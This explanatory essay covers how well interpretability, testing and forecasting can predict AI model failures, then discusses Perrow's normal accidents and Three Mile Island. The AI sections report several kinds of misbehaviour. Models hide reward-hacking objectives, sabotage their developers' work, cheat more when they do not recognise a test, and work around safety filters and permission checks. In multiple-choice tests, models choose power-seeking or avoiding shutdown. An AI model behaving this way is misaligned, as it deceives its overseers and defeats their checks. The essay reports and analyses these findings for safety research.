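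A researcher who knows this can predict what an intervention will do. If they replace "Texas" with a "California" feature that adds 3 points to Sacramento and Los Angeles, the model should answer Sacramento. They can also predict the model's answers to new questions. It should answer Austin for any Texan town that activates "Texas". If a town is too obscure to activate "Texas", Austin and Sacramento tie on 4 points each, and the model will often be wrong.

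Predictions about new questions matter more for avoiding accidents than predictions about interventions, because users ask new questions and do not edit activations. They can also show which of two explanations is right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that makes gender errors. The model might use professions as a proxy for gender, or it might rely on gender directly. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and only their different predictions for unfamiliar text can decide between them. Yet researchers have mostly tested their explanations with interventions.

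### Predicting answers to new inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a mechanism helps to predict a model's mistakes under distribution shift. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model, on five tasks. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Earlier research had indicated that models do this by comparing the price with each limit, and Huang and colleagues located the part of the activations that holds the result.

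1. Run the model on a new prompt, and record its answer and the relevant part of its activations.
2. Run the model on a familiar prompt that it answers correctly, but replace that part of the activations with the part from the new prompt.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the mechanism implies. In the simplest case, this is the same answer it gave to the new prompt.
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. If nine out of ten give the expected answer, the score is 0.9.

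A high score suggests that the model handled the new prompt with its usual mechanism, so its answer is probably right. If the score is low, the model probably reached its answer in some other way and got it wrong.

They compared this with two methods that require no knowledge of the mechanism. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other is a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would get 0.5.

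| Task | Change from familiar prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which person does a sentence refer to? | Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions | Distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Prompt rephrased | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

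The price task shows that a good result under familiar conditions can mislead. On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 and the mechanism-based method scored 0.91. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.63 but the mechanism-based method fell only to 0.86. Across ten such changes, the mechanism-based method did best in eight and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Predictions also generally improved as the researchers located a mechanism more accurately.

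The advantage was small for exam questions, probably because they range from law to algebra and researchers know little about how the model answers them. It would presumably also be small for advice on drug doses. The method also requires running the model first, so it predicts whether an answer is right rather than what the answer will be. That is still valuable if a company can hold back an answer, or an agent's action, until the check is complete.

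A model's internals can also indicate how it will handle a kind of input it has never seen. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. During training, a model could always get the right answer either by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or by checking that the brackets nested properly. For example, "(())" passes both tests and "(()" fails both. The researchers then tested the models on sequences like "))((", which pass the first test but fail the second.

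All the models had scored at least 99% on ordinary examples, so nobody could tell from those scores which rule a model had learned. On the new sequences, some models counted and others checked the nesting. A third group relied on the first bracket alone, which they had not done on ordinary examples.

The researchers could often tell in advance which models would check the nesting by looking at their attention heads, the components of a transformer that control how much it draws on each earlier token. If certain heads in a model singled out the brackets that broke the nesting rule, or the ones that didn't, the model usually applied the rule to the new sequences. They found a similar warning sign in 79 models that turned statements into questions.

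Some of these heads helped to predict that a model would apply the nesting rule, even though they made it worse at doing so. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, models with one type of head became worse at applying the rule, but models with another type became better. A pattern inside a model can therefore help to predict its behaviour without causing it. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by only 0.6% on average, so a change that seems harmless under familiar conditions may greatly affect a model's behaviour under new ones.

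These experiments show that it is possible to predict a model's behaviour from its internals, but they were about as easy as such a test can be. The researchers knew which rules to expect and could compare hundreds of tiny models. A company with a new chatbot has one enormous model and no list of the rules it might have learned.

### Harmful requests and harmful answers

Recognising a harmful request is different from predicting a harmful answer. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests gave this a score of 0.998, while another trained to predict unsafe responses gave it 0.069. The model refused, so both probes were right, but the first score would have been badly wrong as a forecast of the model's behaviour.

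The second probe did well more generally. It read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated any text, and achieved an AUC of 0.983 on Llama. On harmful requests alone it reached 0.973, so it did more than distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Similar probes for three other models scored between 0.889 and 0.938. This is a limited but useful kind of case prediction, in which the probe predicts whether the response is likely to be unsafe but not what it will contain. In one timing test, processing the prompt for a probe took about 1.2% as long as generating a response and having another model judge it.

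These numbers warrant caution, partly because other AI models decided which responses counted as unsafe, and the probe may have learned some of their mistakes. Older probes in the same study performed little better than chance on requests that mixed languages, and small, deliberate changes to the activations reversed their rankings in all ten setups the researchers attacked. Ordinary users cannot edit a chatbot's activations, but the result shows that a probe can fail when someone tries to defeat it.

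Sparse autoencoders did worse than probes in a test at Google DeepMind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and tested them on others. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect on the new jailbreaks. A single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

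Smith and colleagues had expected features to generalise better, because a detector built from a few clear concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. They decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but to keep using them as a tool. The features had helped them find faults in the data. For example, prompts from one source were more likely to end in brackets, which a probe could have wrongly treated as a sign of harmful intent. The experiment is evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but not against looking inside models, since the probe that outperformed them also reads activations.

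### The search for a hidden objective

People who train a probe know what they want to detect, but someone auditing a new model may not. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game Anthropic ran in 2025 to practise the harder task of finding an unknown problem. One team gave a model a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

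The first team mixed invented documents into the model's training data. The documents described 52 flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The team then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and trained it to hide why it was doing so. The model also began to exploit the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for that. One was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

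A deeper explanation can improve prediction, as in this case. An auditor who knows that the model does whatever it has learned that the scoring systems prefer can predict both the chocolate in savoury recipes and the strange poems. Knowing only about the chocolate would give the auditor no reason to expect the poems.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Yes |
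| 2 | Model, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model, training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

The researcher who solved the game for the first team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that became active. One of these features led the researcher to the invented documents. The third team prompted the model to continue a fake private note that said "I should remember not to mention", and its responses pointed the team towards the same documents.

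Amodei reasonably presents the game as evidence that interpretability can help find faults, but access to the training data seems to have mattered more. The only team that failed was the one without the data. No team had access to the model's internals without the data, so the game cannot show how much a team could have found from the internals alone. Marks and colleagues also found that the fastest team could have used a simple search of the data by meaning instead of the sparse autoencoder, although the autoencoder worked better than that search in other cases. They acknowledge that stating the secret openly in the training documents may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data.

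Auditors can catch some faults without examining a model's internals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not train them to hide it. A researcher studied transcripts from an automated auditor and, within two hours, correctly separated the three saboteurs from two harmless models. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three. Interpretability is most useful when a fault does not show in ordinary behaviour, a case this experiment did not test.

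### How close is reliable detection?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was also willing to bet that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

Anthropic has since begun to use these methods on the models it sells, and it reports the findings in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says that Anthropic tried several interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *Section 4a* of an online summary of that card, features for rule violation and concealment were regularly active while the model broke rules, even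 when its written reasoning showed no sign of this. *Section 4b* says that Anthropic used features for concepts such as deception to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts automatically. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Google DeepMind had given a lower priority the year before.

The method that turns activations into sentences may reveal when a model is treating its situation as a test. The technology blog RoboRhythms, in *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), reports that Anthropic found internal signs of this in Claude on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it shows these signs, its test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

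These successes don't show how many problems the methods miss. The organisers of an auditing game know what they hid, but nobody has a complete list of the faults in a commercial model. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This suggests that Anthropic was not yet confident of catching most faults. By December 2026, the published evidence still fell well short of the goal for 2027.

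More research might have brought that goal closer, but it is hard to measure how much has been done. The review by Barez and colleagues runs to more than 180 pages and distinguishes six research programmes, so the field is no longer tiny. Amodei mentions teams at several large AI companies, a few specialist companies, non-profits and academics, and thinks the field needs many more people. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) says only that companies and institutes have spent "millions of dollars" over about fifteen years. That is too vague to show whether the field has too little money, and the article argues that it gets too much.

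### Is full understanding the wrong goal?

AI Frontiers' article criticises mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its smallest parts upwards. It compares this to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the atmosphere, an objection similar to the one from computational irreducibility. It also argues that an advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out almost everything. Such an explanation mainly loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

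The article also points to the poor record of interpretability research. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. Researchers found in 2020 that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random numbers, so those maps cannot have shown much about what the network had learned. Google DeepMind later spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs one task, but the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

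AI Frontiers recommends looking instead for broad patterns across many components, such as one that corresponds to honesty. This is still interpretability in the wider sense, and the success of simple probes supports this approach. So the disagreement is largely about how detailed an explanation needs to be.

Defenders of the detailed approach can reply that an incomplete explanation may still help people find faults. Smith and colleagues, despite their disappointing results, think a decent approximation might be enough to debug a mysterious failure or detect a deceptive model. Amodei likewise says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that each advance makes problems easier to diagnose.

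The experiment by Huang and colleagues offers an answer to the worry about unusual cases. Their method only needs to detect that the usual mechanism is no longer producing the model's output, not explain how the model handles a strange prompt. A short explanation of the normal case can therefore help to expose the exceptions. However, this works only where someone has already found the normal mechanism, and nobody has done so for most of what a chatbot does.

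Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of interpretability, because people may trust an explanation that is partial or wrong. Suppose a bank uses a probe that catches half of its agent's dangerous mistakes. The bank will have half as many accidents if someone acts on every warning, but it could have more than before if managers drop other checks because they think the probe is enough. The probe also doesn't limit the size of a loss, since a single missed mistake could still be very expensive.

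## How far can testing predict what a model will do?

Developers can test a model without knowing how it works internally. They give it thousands of tasks, count the failures and use the count to predict how often it will fail after release. This works well for common failures. If a chatbot gets 50 out of 1,000 questions about train times wrong, it will probably get about 5% wrong next month too, as long as passengers keep asking similar questions. But the worst accidents may come from failures so rare that they never show up in a test.

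### What a clean result proves

Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot 10,000 questions about drug doses and gets no dangerous answers. The chatbot may never give one, but a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one in 50,000 questions on average would also have an 82% chance of this result.

To find out how high the failure rate could be, let *p* be the chance of a dangerous answer to each question. If the questions are independent of one another, the chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

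(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the hospital would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
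|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but 10,000 tests without a dangerous answer cannot rule out 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses.

The clean tests don't rule out a dangerous answer in the next 10,000 questions. At a failure rate of 0.03%, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. To be confident that this chance was no more than 5%, the hospital would need about 584,000 clean tests, or about 58 for each question it expects from patients.

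The rule also assumes that each test adds new information. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, other AI models tested it in invented scenarios, in about 4,100 investigations. If a behaviour never appeared and the investigations were all independent, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.07% of investigations. But the investigations used only about 2,100 sets of instructions, and two different investigators tried many of these once each. If the second attempts added no new information, the limit would be nearer 0.14%.

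### One failure in a billion

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated that flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

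Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli looked at an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program's chance of failing on each input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If progress continued at that pace, the program would be reliable enough for the aircraft after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

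AI developers have a large advantage over NASA because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete 10 billion hours of testing in about 14 months. Butler and Finelli also accepted that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that acts rarely and takes little time to test. If such a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years.

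However, somebody has to check whether each output is right, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that this often takes longer than producing it. A computer can check a sum in an instant, but a pharmacist might need several minutes to check advice on drug doses, so checking three billion answers this way would be impossible. Another AI model could do the checking, but if it always misses a certain kind of dangerous answer, the test won't detect that kind however many answers the model checks.

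Few uses of AI need to be as reliable as flight software. A shop can tolerate a chatbot that recommends the wrong size of curtain once in 1,000 conversations, and a few thousand tests are enough to show that the error rate is not much higher.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three counts all safe answers equally, although some were much closer to being dangerous than others. A model that refused a harmful request might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of complying, or a one-in-fifty chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences in probability to predict failures that had not yet happened.

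1. For each test prompt, find the probability *p* that the model gives a certain harmful output. The researchers read this from the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, or ran the prompt many times.
2. Keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
4. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, such as one prompt in 100 or one in 1,000. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line.
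5. Extend the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line, it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold step, to 5.2 and then 3.9. The forecast is therefore 0.56% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000. A company that tested 1,000 prompts without seeing a failure would learn that, over 100,000 prompts, its customers may well find one that produces the harmful output about once in 50 attempts.

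Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts asking several versions of Claude how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had 100,000 prompts for each substance, so they could make a forecast from a few hundred and check it against the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close.

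A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% counts as a success whether the true risk is 0.1% or 10%. But most of the errors were overestimates. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest.

They also gave Claude instructions such as "you are a health assistant", then used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does as an agent with real tools.

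These results are evidence against the claim that a black box's failure rates can't be predicted, because the method needs only the model's outputs and their probabilities. However, the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users start asking for different things or when attackers change their prompts in response to the model's refusals.

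### Do new abilities appear without warning?

One model's test results may not hold for its successor, which may be able to do things the earlier model could not. Developers can forecast one property of a larger model well, namely its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −ln *p* is 3.9 when *p* is 2% and 0.7 when *p* is 50%. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase model size, training data and computing power.

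Particular skills have seemed harder to predict than the loss. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the loss fell smoothly in the models that led up to OpenAI's GPT-3, but their performance at arithmetic and translation rose abruptly once they exceeded tens of billions of parameters. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that an ability counts as emergent only if nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from smaller models.

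Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, gets each digit right with the same probability, and earns a mark only if all ten are right. Its chance of earning the mark is the probability for one digit raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
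|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test counts an answer as correct only when every digit is right, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 70% accuracy on each digit appears to have learned nothing. As it improves further, its score rises sharply. A researcher who had tracked accuracy on each digit could have predicted this jump. The jump is still real for the user, because an invoice with one wrong digit out of ten is wrong.

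Later work has not settled the dispute. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies that found sharp jumps even with smooth metrics. It also describes evidence that a model performs a hard task no better than chance until its loss drops below a certain level. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions another explanation for many of the apparent jumps, which is that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness contested.

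An ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. According to the 2025 review, researchers compared 34 transformers during training, and every one with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier parts of a text after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Anyone who knew about the first few models could have predicted when this would happen in the next.

But many skills do not follow a trend that forecasters could use. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of 46 tasks. On the rest, as models grew, performance fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no pattern. Realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental set-up could also break a trend that had held. So even a good forecast of a model's loss is a poor guide to whether the model will be able to bypass a company's access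 controls, for example.

Developers can test a new model for a particular ability before they release it, so they don't have to rely on forecasts. An unforeseen ability is most dangerous if nobody thinks to test for it, or if the model can already use real tools during training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often adapt a finished model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. This can change the model much more than the company intended. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began responding to general prompts in toxic ways. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model. It did not occur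 when the researchers used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. As in Anthropic's auditing game, the model learned something more general than its trainers had put into the examples.

Fine-tuning on narrow material other than insecure code can also lead a model to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports material. Each model answered 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

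Even harmless fine-tuning examples may lead a model to give misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes one model fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and another on a taste for toilet humour. Both were asked eight general questions, and 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.52% of the second's. An earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code had produced 4.01%.

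Small differences between these rates mean little. In the experiment with harmless preferences, another AI model marked each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. A different marker or a cut-off of 40 could have produced a different rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen sets of training examples, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in different ways. Some models were much more susceptible than others, with no clear link to their size. Fine-tuning also made all of them less coherent and some of them less competent, so a wrong answer may reflect lost knowledge rather than malice.

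Nobody can yet reliably predict from a set of training examples how far the damage will spread. Detecting it after training is much easier. If a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers, a tester who asks it 100 general questions has a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. But a company that has trained a model to write code may test only its code, and asking general questions would have seemed pointless before Betley and colleagues published their results.

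### Conditions that the test left out

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 test questions were all in English, but 1% of its patients write in Polish, and the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10% of Polish questions. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.1%, more than three times the upper limit that the hospital calculated, and a billion uses would produce at least a million dangerous answers. Testing more questions in English would push the calculated limit even further below the actual failure rate.

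A company can reduce this distribution shift by testing the model on real questions from a trial with a few customers. Jones and colleagues suggest this too, but note that it does not deal with changes over time. For example, people who find that a chatbot explains prescriptions well may start asking it whether to stop taking their medicine.

The same caution applies to the impressive test results that companies publish. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their instructions when they faced a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0% of the time. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", partly because models may detect when they are being tested.

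### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Repeating the laboratory test would not have shown regulators how much the cars polluted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often have tidy instructions, invented companies and unusually easy opportunities to misbehave.

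*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. One question, for example, was whether the conversation arose from a genuine need. The more often a model's answers pointed to a test, the higher the transcript's score. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would give 0.5.

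In each family of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. Google's two models, for example, scored 0.76 and 0.87. All three companies have since released more capable models, which may do better still.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes that the models answered honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's actual traffic. The experiment also did not examine whether a model behaves differently once it has recognised a test, which matters most for prediction.

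The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far had only modest effects on what it did. A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in a newer model. It gave Claude models a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Starting the prompt with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share only fell from 57% to 53%.

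The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 in a recognisable benchmark would have underestimated its cheating about fivefold. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other traps, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic examined the activations of an early version of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model took an unauthorised action after apparently thinking that its surroundings were fake and that someone had given it an opening to do so. A person playing a flight simulator may crash the plane for fun. If a model likewise misbehaves only because it thinks the situation is fake, the test overstates how dangerous it would be in real use, unless it one day mistakes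 a real situation for a simulation.

Developers therefore need to know how often a model recognises tests and how this changes its behaviour. The blogger cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that developers publish too little about the change in behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools found signs that the model believed it was being tested and that this belief affected something it did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

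Some testers have withheld results or conclusions because the model appeared to know it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had the chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also knew when it didn't say so, because all the tests were variations on three scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model spoke so often about being tested.

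Interpretability can partly address the problem of models recognising tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers found the pattern of activations linked to recognising a test, weakened it and saw the model's behaviour change. A developer can use this method to estimate how the model would act if it believed a situation was real, although the estimate's accuracy is limited by how well researchers understand the pattern.

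Developers can also count failures in real use, where a model is right to believe the situation is real. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use and caught it working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Even at a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 10,000 responses would have had only a 63% chance of including at least one such case. However, the count leaves out any failures the monitoring missed, and Anthropic could start counting only once the model was already working on real tasks.

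## Does complexity make accidents unavoidable?

A model is usually one part of a system that also includes other software, other models and people. The system can fail even if every part has passed its own tests. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems accidents of this kind are inevitable, however careful everyone is. IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* reports that Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate the one at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

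### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, which shut itself down a few seconds later. It still needed cooling, because radioactive material in the core goes on producing heat after a shutdown. Perrow's explanation of what happened next rests on four failures:

1. The pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed air that worked some of the plant's valves. The same leak had happened at least twice before.
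2. Emergency pumps started, but valves on both of their pipes were closed, so no water got through. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights.
3. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape.
4. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the relief valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the valve's power had gone off.

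No instrument measured how much water covered the core. The operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which normally worked. But the leak lowered the pressure so much that water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the tank. So the tank's gauge rose while the reactor was emptying. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, more than 800 gallons a minute were then leaving the cooling system and 50 were going in.

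More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. Someone closed a backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. Over half of the core melted, but very little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the 2 million people nearby received an average dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, with no detectable effects on health.

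In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that the operators could easily have handled any of the four failures by itself. But nobody had foreseen the combination, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Some details fit this account less well. Investigators found that the closed emergency valves, which an operator opened after eight minutes, added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The operators also had a clue that the relief valve was open, because the pipe below it reached 285°F and, under an emergency procedure, 200°F indicated an open valve. They dismissed the reading because a small leak normally kept the pipe at nearly 200°F.

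### Interactions and coupling

In Perrow's theory, such accidents can happen in systems with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means the parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in one can disrupt the other. Perrow calls systems without this property linear. Tight coupling means the parts have little slack between them, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

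| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Most factories | Universities |

If a dam cracks, engineers can understand what is happening but may be unable to stop the water. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the department can postpone it. In a nuclear plant, the operators may have to act before they understand what has gone wrong.

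Engineers can't get rid of the danger by checking every combination of failures in advance. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failed parts and about 41 billion sets of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless or extremely unlikely, but there are so many that one of the dangerous ones may eventually occur.

Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each device is another part that can fail or mislead someone. The space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too. The spare seal had also made managers more confident about launching in cold weather.

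### What "normal" means

Perrow uses "normal accident" or "system accident" for an accident that results from the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. The term means that such accidents are "inevitable (and thus 'normal') but rare". Given enough time, a system with both properties will have one, but the theory doesn't give the accident rate for any particular system.

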